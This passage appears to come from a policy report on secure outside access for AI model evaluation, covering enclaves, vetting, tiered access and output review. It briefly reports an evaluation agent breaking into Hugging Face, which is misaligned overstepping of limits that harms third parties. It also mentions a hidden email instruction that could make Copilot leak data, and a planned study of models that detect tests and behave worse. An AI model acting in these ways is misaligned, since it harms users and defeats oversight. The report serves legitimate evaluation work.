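The trial used a public model and public test data. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes as an open-source stand-in for Anthropic's own. The test was five rows from a public set of biology questions. Once everything was set up, the run took under two hours, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025).

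Bucknall and colleagues identify two further limits. The trial covered only benchmarking, in which a model answers a fixed set of questions, so the evaluator could not examine the model's internal workings. The trial also revealed the model's architecture (the number, size and type of its layers) to the evaluator. GPT-2's architecture is public, but frontier developers often keep theirs secret because a better architecture can save a great deal of computing power.

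The trial did show that a company and a government body could agree on a procedure and carry it out. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* still said the technique would need "significant efficiency improvements" to be practical for frontier models.

### Google's double-blind test

The first test in which the model and the prompts were both real secrets came in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that Google put one of its Gemini models into an enclave with outsiders' confidential prompts. AVERI used prompts on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had processed them before, and they came from a reserve held by MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

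Trask and colleagues, who include staff from Google and the organizations that took part, explain the method. In outline it works like this:

1. One side starts an enclave on a cloud service. The chip contains secret numbers from the factory, which it uses to sign messages, and its manufacturer vouches for the signature.
2. The enclave computes a fingerprint of all the software it has loaded, and signs it.
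3. Each side compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. If they match, the developer sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted prompts.
4. Each side reviews the code the other wants to run. Either may black out parts of its code, but the blacked-out parts may use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
5. When both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever they agreed should have it.

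Google's code for running Gemini contains trade secrets, so AVERI can't read all of it. But the blacked-out lines are only allowed to add or multiply numbers, so AVERI doesn't need to read them to know that they won't send the prompts to Google.

In the pilot, this rule did not cover all of Google's code. Gemini relies on some proprietary functions, and the engineers judged that replacing them with open ones would take too much work. Google told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement. Outsiders also could not rebuild every part of the system's software to check its fingerprint, and the parties relied on Google's own service to verify the enclave's signed report.

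Trask and colleagues explain that the guarantees hold as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude, but here the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has doubts about this situation. In its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), it accepts that the technology makes attacks harder, but not that it can protect data against a targeted attack by a hostile administrator.

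OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google DeepMind was "unable to see" the prompts and responses, which is a little too strong given the gaps that Trask and colleagues describe. More accurately, Google would have had to attack its own system to see the prompts, whereas with an ordinary API it receives them automatically. This is still a real improvement for AVERI, since Google would gain little from such an attack and would risk its reputation.

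The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, fit on a single chip and was well behind Google's best. Larger models need many chips, and Trask and colleagues leave multi-machine enclaves to future work. In their experience, the main obstacle is now the hours people spend on legal agreements and on reviewing each other's code, rather than computing time.

The pilot gave the evaluators better protection for their prompts but no more access to the model than an API would. AVERI received Gemini's answers but no activations.

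### Reading activations inside an enclave

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has worked on letting outsiders study a model's internals without giving them its weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues for such evaluations and for making them secure. In 2026 Tlaie tested the idea on enclaves from Tinfoil. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), published on Tinfoil's website, reports the results. Tinfoil sells the technology, which is a reason to discount its enthusiasm somewhat, but the measurements are specific and not all of them are favorable.

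The model was GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, running on eight Nvidia H200 chips. Tlaie used vllm-lens, a tool from Britain's AI Security Institute that copies a model's activations as each layer runs. With the tool attached, GLM-5.1 took 33.4% longer inside the enclave than outside it, compared with 6.7% longer without the tool.

The difference comes from how instructions reach the graphics chips. The main processor sends them hundreds of small instructions to produce each token. To save time, the software normally records this sequence once and replays it for each new token. A replay skips the extra code that copies activations, so vllm-lens has to turn the recording off and send every instruction separately. In an enclave, all that traffic has to be encrypted.

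These percentages leave out the larger slowdown, which comes from vllm-lens rather than the enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma also give timings in seconds, apparently for a different model. A run took 0.445 seconds with ordinary software and no enclave, 1.567 with vllm-lens, and 2.168 with vllm-lens inside an enclave. Testing the internals inside an enclave therefore took almost five times as long as ordinary use. They think a better design could reduce the slowdown by limiting it to the layers under study. For an audit of a few thousand prompts, even a fivefold slowdown is probably bearable.

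OpenMined, which Tlaie joined in September, advertises an overhead of 5–7% at this scale. That matches the figure for ordinary use of the model, so an evaluator who wants activations should expect considerably more overhead.

Speed is also the easier part to demonstrate. GLM-5.1's weights are already public, so leaking them during the test would have done no harm. The same was true of GPT-2 in 2024. Testing a closed model would require a reliable limit on what the evaluator can take out. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes a design very close to the one McCann-Sayles and Verma attribute to Pour Demain. A standard interface would let evaluators run approved kinds of analysis without seeing the weights, and a controlled exit would restrict what leaves. The paper rates the enclaves as ready for use, but the interface still needs to be built and tested.

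*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the same gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those that exist. Google's pilot used a closed model but gave no access to its internals, while Pour Demain's test gave that access on an open model. A developer would have to combine the two approaches to give an outside evaluator the activations she wanted in the biological weapons example.

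### What could go wrong

In May 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, published a report by Hurel and colleagues that lists what developers fear from outside access, which makes their reluctance easier to assess. The report draws on three workshops and on consultations with 39 experts in all, from developers, evaluators, government and cybersecurity. Google, one of the companies whose access policies are in question, supported the project, although several evaluators also took part.

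The report names seven categories of risk. Its examples show where the evidence comes from.

| Risk | What happens | Example in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone steals the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers | OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek may have copied its models by querying them on a large scale |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training process to build a similar model | US charges against a former Google employee over secrets about its AI data centers |
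| Model manipulation | Someone changes the model itself, for example by adding a backdoor | WormGPT, a tool for criminals built on an open model |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone tricks an unchanged model into ignoring its safeguards | A hidden instruction in an email that could make Microsoft's Copilot leak private data |
| Credential compromise | Someone steals an approved user's login | Thieves who used stolen digital keys from a chatbot to reach companies' customer data |
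| Accidental exposure | Sensitive material gets out by mistake | The leak of Meta's LLaMA |
| Access persistence | Access stays open after it should have ended | An Anthropic contractor's folder that anyone could open |

Only the LLaMA case involves researchers whom a developer had approved to study its model. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that the examples are not necessarily about evaluation and that some of the threats are hypothetical. The list is a sensible guide to what a developer should guard against, but it provides little evidence that evaluators have caused harm. However, developers rarely disclose incidents, so there may be cases unknown outside the companies.

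The report rates how severe each of these risks is for six types of access, which range from sending the model simple queries to accessing the computers that run it. (A more detailed list in the report has seven types because it separates reading a model's internals from changing them.) The ratings are provisional and reflect the experts' judgment. For each risk, the report also proposes safeguards and assigns responsibility for them to the developer, the evaluator or both.

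Its most useful observation is that deeper access is not always more dangerous. A user with black-box access can collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model, and a stolen login is a problem at any level of access. A developer that refuses to share activations but is careless about who holds its API keys may be putting its safeguards in the wrong place.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers copies of its new language model, LLaMA. The complete model, including its weights, soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anybody could download it. US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley later wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to complain that Meta had released the model without restricting access to it.

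Hurel and colleagues classify this as accidental exposure. It was an accident from Meta's point of view, but somebody had to upload the weights to a file-sharing network. It looks more like the kind of failure UK Biobank had, in which the holder relied on its conditions of use and had no control over the copies.

The leak is a strong argument against giving out weights, even to approved people, but a much weaker one against letting them run tests on the developer's own computers or in an enclave, where they never have a file to upload.

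### Governments as gatekeepers

Governments can demand access that developers would be unlikely to offer a university. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to supply documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model and request access through APIs or other technical means, including source code. That power took effect in August.

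Outsiders could benefit indirectly, because the Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, though they would work on the Commission's questions rather than their own. RUSI adds that developers are wary of giving the Commission's AI Office access because it is a regulator. This is understandable, since the people testing the model can also fine its owner.

The depth of these evaluations is not settled. On March 12, the Commission published draft rules for its proceedings. In its comments on the draft, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argued that the depth of access affects the rigor of an evaluation and confidence in its findings. Article 92 mentions source code but not weights or activations, so a developer could argue that API access is enough.

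In the United States, an executive order in early June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government certain models before any other partner sees them. A classified threshold determines which models qualify. RUSI considers this a worse precedent than the European law because outsiders cannot see the criteria.

Ten days later, on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for "any foreign national" inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier. The government cited national security, and there was also a disagreement over a possible jailbreak that adversaries might exploit. Anthropic cut off all its customers, including Americans, to avoid having to work out who was covered.

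This order applied to every foreign national, with no exception for allies or for people already working with the company, whereas NIH's ban on sharing genomic data applies to institutions in six countries. As worded, the order would have ended access for a British evaluator with a signed agreement, even halfway through a study and regardless of what the developer had promised.

The dispute had eased by a G7 meeting later that month. President Trump said Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, and the company and the White House were working on a way to judge how serious a model's flaws are. The shutdown kept Anthropic's Fable models off the market only briefly. By mid-November the public could use a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked ahead of every other model.

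## Vetting and tiered access: what carries over to AI models

AI developers already vet some outsiders, mostly customers rather than researchers studying the models. OpenAI publishes detailed rules for Daybreak, which gives approved security teams models that refuse fewer requests about hacking. The US government also helps decide which "trusted partners" may use certain new models early. The table compares both with the older regimes. It leaves out OpenSAFELY, whose main protection is that researchers never see the records. Dashes mark gaps in the evidence.

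| Regime | Who admits | Main test | Time to a decision | Sanction for the researcher | Appeal after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US statistics research centers | The agency that holds the data | A lawful purpose (at the Census Bureau, a benefit to its own work) and a background check | 53 days on average for one agency, 129 for several, plus the background check | Fine of up to $250,000, five years in prison, bans | The Evidence Act calls for one |
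| British statistics accreditation | UK Statistics Authority | Public interest, qualifications, training | — | Up to two years in prison | — |
| UK Biobank | UK Biobank | An approved project and a contract with the institution | — | Suspension, sometimes of the whole institution | — |
| Genomic archives | A committee for each dataset | Fit with patients' consent, ethics approval | Within a week (42% of members surveyed), four weeks or more (27%) | Loss of access | — |
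| INCITE supercomputer time | Facility managers, after outside peer review and with DOE's approval | Scientific merit, readiness to use the machine | About five months from the deadline | Loss of unused hours, no renewal | Only for procedural or clerical errors |
| Facebook's partnerships | Outside academics | Peer review (2018), invitation (2020) | — | — | — |
| Non-public platform data in the EU | A national regulator | Seven conditions, including research on systemic risks | 80 working days, extendable | — | The researcher gets reasons, but only the platform can ask for changes or mediation |
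| AI evaluation before release | The developer | Private agreement | — | End of access | Terms are private |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | OpenAI | Identity, trust, risk, intended use | — | Return to ordinary access | Contact with customer support |
| US "trusted partners" | Federal agencies and the developer | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |

Only two of the schemes in the table carry a possible prison sentence, and both have a statutory basis. The schemes run by AI developers look most like UK Biobank's, in which the data holder writes and enforces the terms itself.

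### A credential that developers could share

In the OpenAI forum post *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher complained that Anthropic's equivalent program had accepted them instantly while OpenAI's kept turning them away. Support staff replied that they could not escalate the case. The researcher suspected a software bug, and nobody has confirmed the account, but it illustrates the effort wasted when each company vets the same people from scratch.

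British accreditation avoids much of that waste because researchers prove their qualifications once every five years and in between need approval only for each new project. Genomic Passports do something similar with signed statements that expire. A credential for AI researchers could borrow from both and have four fields.

| Field | Example | Who vouches for it | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
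| Identity | A government ID check and a physical security key | An identity-checking service | She loses the key, or the check expires |
| Employer | A university laboratory, with its funders and other clients | The university | She leaves |
| Approved purpose | To find out whether one named model hides knowledge of biological weapons | A review panel | The study ends |
| Depth of access | That model's activations, on the developer's servers, without the weights | The developer | The developer retires the model, or she breaks a condition |

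Developers could accept one another's checks on identity and employment with little risk. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a government ID check for individual members. OpenAI gave existing members until October 1, 2026 to meet its new account-security rules. A physical key is harder to lend than a password, which matters given the borrowed accounts at UK Biobank, but a member can still hand one to a colleague.

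One developer's approval for a certain depth of access should not carry over to other developers. Suppose Google lets a researcher read activations because Anthropic did. If she is dishonest, Google loses its secrets and Anthropic loses nothing, so Google has good reason to decide for itself. Approval of a study's purpose can carry over more easily, because a developer could accept a panel's finding that the study is genuine without agreeing to host it.

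The employer field could exclude good researchers who work alone. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), from disclose.io, a project that promotes policies for reporting security flaws, warns that vetting tends to favor institutions. Daybreak's higher tier, Red, already accepts applications only from organizations. Instead of naming an employer, an independent researcher could submit a record of flaws she has found and reported responsibly. Disclose.io wants developers to define "vetted" in writing so that such researchers can qualify.

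### Penalties, contracts and legal protection

A developer can close an account or sue for breach of contract, but it cannot threaten anyone with prison. It can also design access to make breaches less likely. Charnock and colleagues list confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts that expire automatically, and rules that limit each evaluator to the information the job requires.

Existing criminal law covers some serious cases, as the charges against a former Google employee over AI secrets show. It probably offers less protection against an approved evaluator who carelessly shares a file of activations. The rules for people with sworn status at the Census Bureau cover more, because they can be penalized for disclosing data even if nobody stole it. AI evaluators would face an equivalent penalty only if a legislature created one.

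A legislature that did so would add to the legal risks that researchers already face. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, found that researchers who deliberately provoke bad behavior from a model could lose their accounts when developers enforce their terms, and that few developers had adequate appeals. American anti-hacking law adds to the uncertainty. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed that law so that liability depends on whether a person was entitled to the information at all. Someone who gets a model to produce forbidden text through her own account has therefore arguably broken only the company's terms, but Harrington and Vermeulen think the doubt alone discourages research.

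The federal protections are incomplete. As disclose.io explains, the Justice Department tells prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security research, but a defendant cannot enforce that policy in court. Copyright law bans bypassing technical locks, and its exemption for security research is no defense under other laws. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Copyright Office concluded that this ban does not cover common methods of testing AI models, and the Office granted no exemption for such testing. Researchers who use less common methods may still be at risk.

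Disclose.io examined ten AI bills in seven states, four of them already law, and found that none gave researchers a safe harbor, meaning a promise of legal protection for people who follow certain rules. None made researchers liable for anything, either. Connecticut's law comes closest to a safe harbor because it defines a cyberattack as access without authorization, which excludes authorized tests.

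Companies can offer a safe harbor by contract, and HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, launched in January 2026, gives them a text to adopt. A company that adopts it waives any terms of service that would interfere with good-faith research, promises not to sue or report the researcher, and agrees to vouch for her if someone else sues. A researcher may fall outside the protection if she takes sensitive data, copies the system to build a competitor, or withholds findings until somebody pays. The statement does not bind third parties.

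*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes broader protection that would also cover account suspensions. To qualify, researchers would have to show that they had followed set conditions. Developers could promise much of this now, including not to retaliate over critical findings. But a company can withdraw its own policy, so a researcher who expects to publish something damaging may not want to rely on it.

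A safe harbor also protects only the testing of what a researcher can already reach. It may let her keep her account, but it doesn't give her access to the model's activations. Vetted access would give her more to study, and the two policies complement each other reasonably well. If a statute made leaking a model punishable by prison, it should also protect her when she publishes her findings.

### Whose interests the rules protect

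The Census Bureau's rules mainly protect the people and firms in its records, while rules on access to an AI model mainly protect its owner's property and protect the public from misuse of the model.

Commercial secrecy and public safety call for different treatment. A developer can share its trade secrets with anyone it likes, but it has no right to waive the public's interest in keeping a model without safeguards away from criminals. The risk that output-token probabilities reveal a model's size is commercial, and a confidentiality agreement may be enough to address it. A version without safety training poses a risk to the public because, as Charnock and colleagues note, a malicious evaluator could ask it for help with a cyberattack. An applicant refused access "for security" needs to know which kind of harm the developer fears in order to propose a suitable safeguard.

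Some AI research does involve other people's data. Users tell chatbots private things, and Harrington and Vermeulen suggest strict privacy controls, and possibly accreditation, for researchers who want records of those conversations. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, gives the example of a test for lending discrimination that requires applicants' personal details. The rules of a statistical office would suit both cases with few changes.

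### When a vetting mistake is permanent

Neither a leaked genome nor leaked model weights can be recalled, but harm from the weights can spread faster and more widely. A person who downloads the weights already has the whole model, while a person who buys stolen hospital records still has to identify a patient and find a way to exploit the information. Kembery and colleagues add that one bad decision anywhere creates risks everywhere, and that developers and governments can then no longer tell who is using the model.

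Even good vetting leaves a substantial risk if enough people pass it. Let p be the chance that an approved person leaks the weights, through malice or carelessness, and n the number of people who can get at them. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is:

P(leak) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 in 1,000, the chance is about 2% for 20 people and 18% for 200. These figures are illustrative, but a developer that would accept a 2% chance might well refuse one of 18%.

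The best reply is to limit what each person can take, and the LLaMA leak supports this. If 195 of those 200 people use the model through an interface that doesn't expose the weights, and only five can access the weights file, the chance that an approved person leaks it falls to about 0.5%. The developer could then tolerate more mistakes in vetting and admit more people.

This protects against theft of the weights but not against every kind of misuse. An evaluator who has a version without safeguards can misuse it without stealing the weights. Several people might also combine activations that reveal little separately, so the developer has to consider the total that all of them could take out.

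Limits on the depth of access can also defeat the purpose of an evaluation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluations team became METR, told NTIA that auditors need to simulate the access a criminal would have after stealing a model. Otherwise they may underestimate what the theft would make possible. The more dangerous a model is, the more this access matters, and the more reluctant its developer will be to grant it. Letting auditors fine-tune and alter the model on the developer's own servers would let them do much of what a thief could, without giving them a copy.

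### Tiers for models and tiers for people

A developer can set access tiers by the sensitivity of the resource, so that everyone who wants a model's activations meets the same conditions. It can also set them by trust in the applicant, so that a well-known laboratory gets activations and an unknown applicant gets only a chat interface. In its comments to NTIA, the research organization GovAI favored trust-based tiers for a research API.

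OpenAI's Daybreak combines vetting with tiered access. Members of the lower tier, Blue, get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but still face the ordinary safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The Red tier reduces refusals on Astra too. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized model, requires separate approval. Even approved users have to switch the feature on, and a large contract does not guarantee admission. OpenAI admits in its invitation to apply that the checks will not prevent all misuse. None of these tiers includes access to a model's internals.

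Trust in the person matters most when a defender and a criminal could make the same request. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's evaluation agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to disclose.io, commercial models' safeguards blocked the investigators' first attempts to analyze the attack, so they used an open-weight model on their own computers. Approval in advance might have let them use the commercial models.

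With access to internals, by contrast, the danger lies largely in what the material could reveal, whoever holds it. Tiers based on the resource also leave less room for favoritism, and a doctoral student can find out in advance what she has to do. But somebody must rate the danger of each kind of access. Kembery and colleagues report little data on this, and note that users may be able to extract one part of a model through another. A rating strict enough to stop the worst applicants may also exclude trustworthy ones.

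For access to model internals, it seems better to base the technical limits on the resource and use vetting to decide who may work within them. Trusted people should face the same limits as everyone else, because their accounts can be stolen.

### Who should choose the researchers

INCITE can let outside reviewers make much of the decision about who gets access because DOE owns the supercomputers and wants people to use them. Social Science One's academics also chose researchers independently, but then had to wait for Facebook to hand over the data. An independent panel for AI would at first depend on developers in the same way, because no outside body yet has a closed frontier model to offer independent researchers, or a clear power to make a developer give them access to a model's internals. The European Commission can demand access, but only for its own evaluations.

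*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control over a test's design from control over the resources it needs, such as computers, funding and the model. In twelve African evaluation projects, evaluators who controlled only the design were at most partly independent. The sample is small, and two of the projects ran no models, but joint tests by government AI institutes showed a similar division. Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing for a 2025 exercise, while Singapore and Britain led the testing. Adan and colleagues count a company's free credits as only partial control, because the company can withdraw them. A panel that picked researchers for a developer's own program would have the same weakness, which Facebook's observer called "independence by permission".

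In the United States, the government now makes some of the decisions about who gets access, with poor results for openness. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the June 2026 executive order on early government access disclaimed any licensing system. Later that month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes the company's objection that this should not become "the long-term default". In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for their lists of cybersecurity partners. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

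The government finished its testing framework in August but had still not published it by October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the system as "de facto" licensing. Moving the decision away from the developer has not helped applicants much, since they cannot argue that they meet criteria they have never seen. The episode also showed that a government can block access, but not that it can secure access for an independent researcher.

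Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes another arrangement, which Anthropic has suggested to Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. Developers could pay evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. That condition is sensible but incomplete, because a developer that can also choose its evaluator can give the next contract to whichever was most lenient.

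The same conflict of interest affects every program a developer runs. Harrington and Vermeulen point out that gatekeepers can favor research that suits their own priorities or poses less of a commercial threat. A developer could exclude critics this way without saying so, by judging their proposals a poor fit.

Developers still have a strong case for keeping the decision about who gets access. If an outside panel chooses an evaluator who leaks a model, the panel is embarrassed, but the developer may lose years of work and the public may face an irreversible danger. Given those risks, a developer can reasonably turn someone away on suspicion, without proof. The developer also knows best which combinations of internals would let an outsider rebuild the model, and may be unable to explain a refusal fully without revealing them.

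The company also has to support the approved projects. Charnock and colleagues warn that safeguards take experienced staff, whom a company may not have or be able to spare, and that long evaluations can interfere with release schedules. A panel could therefore approve projects that the company has no engineers to support.

Requiring companies by law to give access may not produce better access, either. Companies often accept outside assessments voluntarily, and Google's double-blind test came about that way. If the law required access, they might do only the minimum, as X did when it assigned three part-time employees to researchers' applications. More than ten months after applications opened, EU regulators had not approved any request for non-public platform data, while a willing developer can admit someone in days. As long as several developers make their own decisions, a researcher refused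 by one can try another.

Most of these arguments support letting the developer veto people and methods, but not letting it choose the questions, where its conflict of interest does the most damage. An independent panel could select the studies and propose people to carry them out, and the developer could reject a person on security grounds within a fixed time. If the panel could then send somebody else to do the same study, the developer could still keep out a bad evaluator but could not use its veto to avoid an awkward subject. EU law already limits platforms in a similar way, giving them 15 days to object and permitting only two grounds.

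ARC pointed NTIA to a more demanding arrangement, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York keeps its own team inside every major bank in the city. An AI regulator could similarly place a few thoroughly vetted examiners inside AI developers, where they would not have to renegotiate access for each new model. But they would work on the regulator's questions, so a university researcher with a different question would still have to apply for access.

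## Secure environments and output checking: what carries over to AI models

Suppose a developer has approved a researcher who wants to know whether its model distinguishes safety tests from ordinary requests. She writes 10,000 prompts, half of them tests, and records the activations at one layer as the model processes each prompt. She then asks to take the recording back to her university.

Each prompt is 500 tokens long, and the layer produces 8,192 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, the recording comes to:

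10,000 × 500 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 82 gigabytes

The model has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at the same precision. But companies typically store large commercial models at only four or eight bits per weight, according to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024). At four bits, the weights fit into 35 gigabytes, so an 82-gigabyte file could hold two complete copies of the model.

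No person can review such a file. Reading its 41 billion numbers at one per second would take about 1,300 years. If the developer's own software made the recording, the reviewer can at least be sure it is genuine. But genuine activations still reveal something about the model, and nobody can say how much.

### Analyzing activations inside the environment

The researcher can probably do without the recording. To answer her question she needs a linear probe, which is a very simple classifier. It multiplies each of the 8,192 activations for a token by a learned coefficient and adds up the results:

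score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₈₁₉₂a₈₁₉₂ + b

A high score means the activations probably came from a test. The probe consists of the coefficients w and the single number b, which together take up about 16 kilobytes, one five-millionth of the size of the recording.

Bucknall and Trager point out that a researcher may be able to train a probe without seeing the exact activations. She could therefore send her code to the model, much as OpenSAFELY's users send theirs to patient records. NNsight, the software library behind NDIF, already works this way for open models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) reports that she can also catch many errors on her own computer before she sends anything, which is part of what OpenSAFELY's dummy patients are for.

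In the example, the server would train the probe on 8,000 of the prompts, test it on the other 2,000 and delete the activations. The researcher would learn how accurate the probe is and, if a reviewer agreed, receive the probe.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider it technically feasible for companies to offer this kind of access to closed models, but a company would first have to make the system more restrictive. NDIF's users can save large sets of activations. They also download an outline of each model's structure before they start, which a closed developer may want to keep secret.

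### Limits on outgoing data

David Bau, who helped create NDIF, proposes one such restriction in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (2024). He suggests limiting how much data all users together can take out, so that copying a very large model would take many months or years and an attentive host would notice. Such a limit would hamper researchers who download activations much more than those who do their analysis inside the facility. With an allowance of 20 megabytes, a researcher could take out about 1,200 probes. A thief would need the full allowance of 1,750 such projects to copy even the 35-gigabyte version of the model.

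The limit works even if she is dishonest. She could hide other data in the probe's coefficients, but 16 kilobytes can hold the activations of only one token. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) similarly uses the number of bits in an activation to bound how much it can reveal about the model input that produced it. The reviewer can also rerun her training code and check that it produces the same probe.

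A data limit does not protect a secret that fits on one page, such as how the company trained the model. Many of the tools that researchers build are also far larger than a linear probe. For example, a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can interpret more easily, would take up about 2 gigabytes if it had 65,000 features for this layer. The researcher would have to leave it in the environment and use it there, as Genomics England requires for models trained on its data.

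### Why statistical rules do not fit

The Census Bureau's reviewers count the people or firms behind each figure. This check does not carry over to activations, which don't describe people or firms. The developer wants to protect a single model, and every output comes from that model, so the count would always be one. Averaging over 10,000 prompts hides the individual prompts but, if anything, describes the model more precisely.

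The Bureau's limits on the number of estimates carry over more easily. It allows 5,000 from one sample before its board must review them. Five thousand three-digit accuracy scores would hold about 6 kilobytes of information, less than half as much as the probe. Such a limit should cover all of the model's users together, since genomic beacons showed that individually harmless answers can reveal sensitive information when combined.

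But a limit on quantity treats all outputs of the same size as equally revealing, and there is no agreed measure of how much an activation or a logit reveals about a model. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025), in *Model Privacy*, note that even research on stealing models through ordinary queries lacks a standard criterion for comparing attacks and defenses. They propose one, which in simplified form is:

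privacy level = min over attacks [ max over models E(difference between model and copy) ]

This scores each attack method by its average error on the model it copies worst with a given number of queries. The best attack is the one with the lowest error, and the larger that error is, the better the protection.

The definition is sensible, but the result depends on which attacks and models it covers, and a new attack can suddenly lower it. The definition also applies to answers to queries rather than activations, so a reviewer can't use it to approve the researcher's file. Wang and colleagues also found that adding independent random noise to each answer is a weak defense, so the kind of noise statistical offices have used may not help much either.

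### What outputs have revealed

Developers have good reason to worry that a model's outputs can reveal parts of the model itself. Carlini and colleagues recovered part of a commercial language model from its outputs, and OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Researchers are still finding leaks, as *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) showed in October.

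Carlini and colleagues recovered only a small part of the model and saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the rest. They also confirmed the width of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo models, meaning how many numbers each layer passes on for a token, but withheld it at OpenAI's request. In the example the width is 8,192, and anyone who receives the probe can find this by counting its coefficients, so even this small output discloses something a developer may treat as a secret.

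Bucknall and colleagues suggest legal agreements as protection when evaluators see logits that could reveal a model's width, and an agreement would probably be enough protection for the probe too. A more cautious developer could keep the probe in the secure environment and let the researcher run new prompts through it there.

Logits need much the same caution as activations. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows that a model's full next-token probabilities contain all the information in its final activations. If the model had a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the researcher saved the logits for every token in her prompts, the file would be about a terabyte. It would be twelve times the size of her recording but contain no more information than the final activations.

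Releasing only the top few logits reduces the problem but does not remove it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that moderately large sets of top logits still carried details of the input that should not have affected the answer. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) also reports that an imitation of a model is easier to train from its logits than from plain labels.

### Three ways to handle an output

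A developer could let software release some outputs by rule, have people review others, and keep the rest inside. For the example, a reasonable division would be:

| Output | Approximate size | Release | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's accuracy on the 2,000 test prompts | A few bytes | By rule | Too small to reveal much, if a quota limits the total |
| Share of answers that changed in an experiment | A few bytes | By rule | Same |
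| Linear probe | 16 kilobytes | By review | A reviewer can retrain it, but it reveals the model's width |
| 2,000 words of the model's answers | 12 kilobytes | By review | The text could be dangerous |
| Top few logits for agreed questions | A few kilobytes | By review | Harmless in small numbers, more revealing in bulk |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2 gigabytes | Not at all | Too large to check, but usable inside |
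| All activations from the layer | 82 gigabytes | Not at all | Room for two compressed copies of the model |
| Weights, or a gradient for every weight | 140 gigabytes | Not at all | The model itself, or as many numbers as it contains |
| All logits | 1 terabyte | Not at all | As revealing as the final activations |

The developer would have to define the outputs in the first group in advance, including how to round them. Software could then release a result within seconds, and staff would have time for the few outputs that need judgment. Much of the researcher's paper could be based on figures from the first group.

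For the second group, reviewers who work for the developer may be tempted to hold back embarrassing results. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines "clean teams" as people who have access to confidential information but are insulated from their organization's competitive decisions. A clean team could review the outputs, with authority to object to dangerous content or to information about how the model was built, but not to the researcher's conclusions. The Census Bureau's reviewers work under a similar restriction.

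### Altering the model

An economist can study tax records without altering them, but a researcher studying a model often needs to change it. For example, suppose a probe detects that a model recognizes when it is being tested. To find out whether that recognition affects the model's behavior, the researcher would have to alter its activations so that a test looks ordinary to it, then see whether it behaves worse. According to *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026), the tools that auditors use often let them both read and write a model's internals.

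Viewing a model's activations and altering them are separate kinds of access. Bucknall and Trager note that a researcher can learn something by switching off part of a model without seeing the original values. A developer could therefore allow some experiments that alter activations even if it refused to show them.

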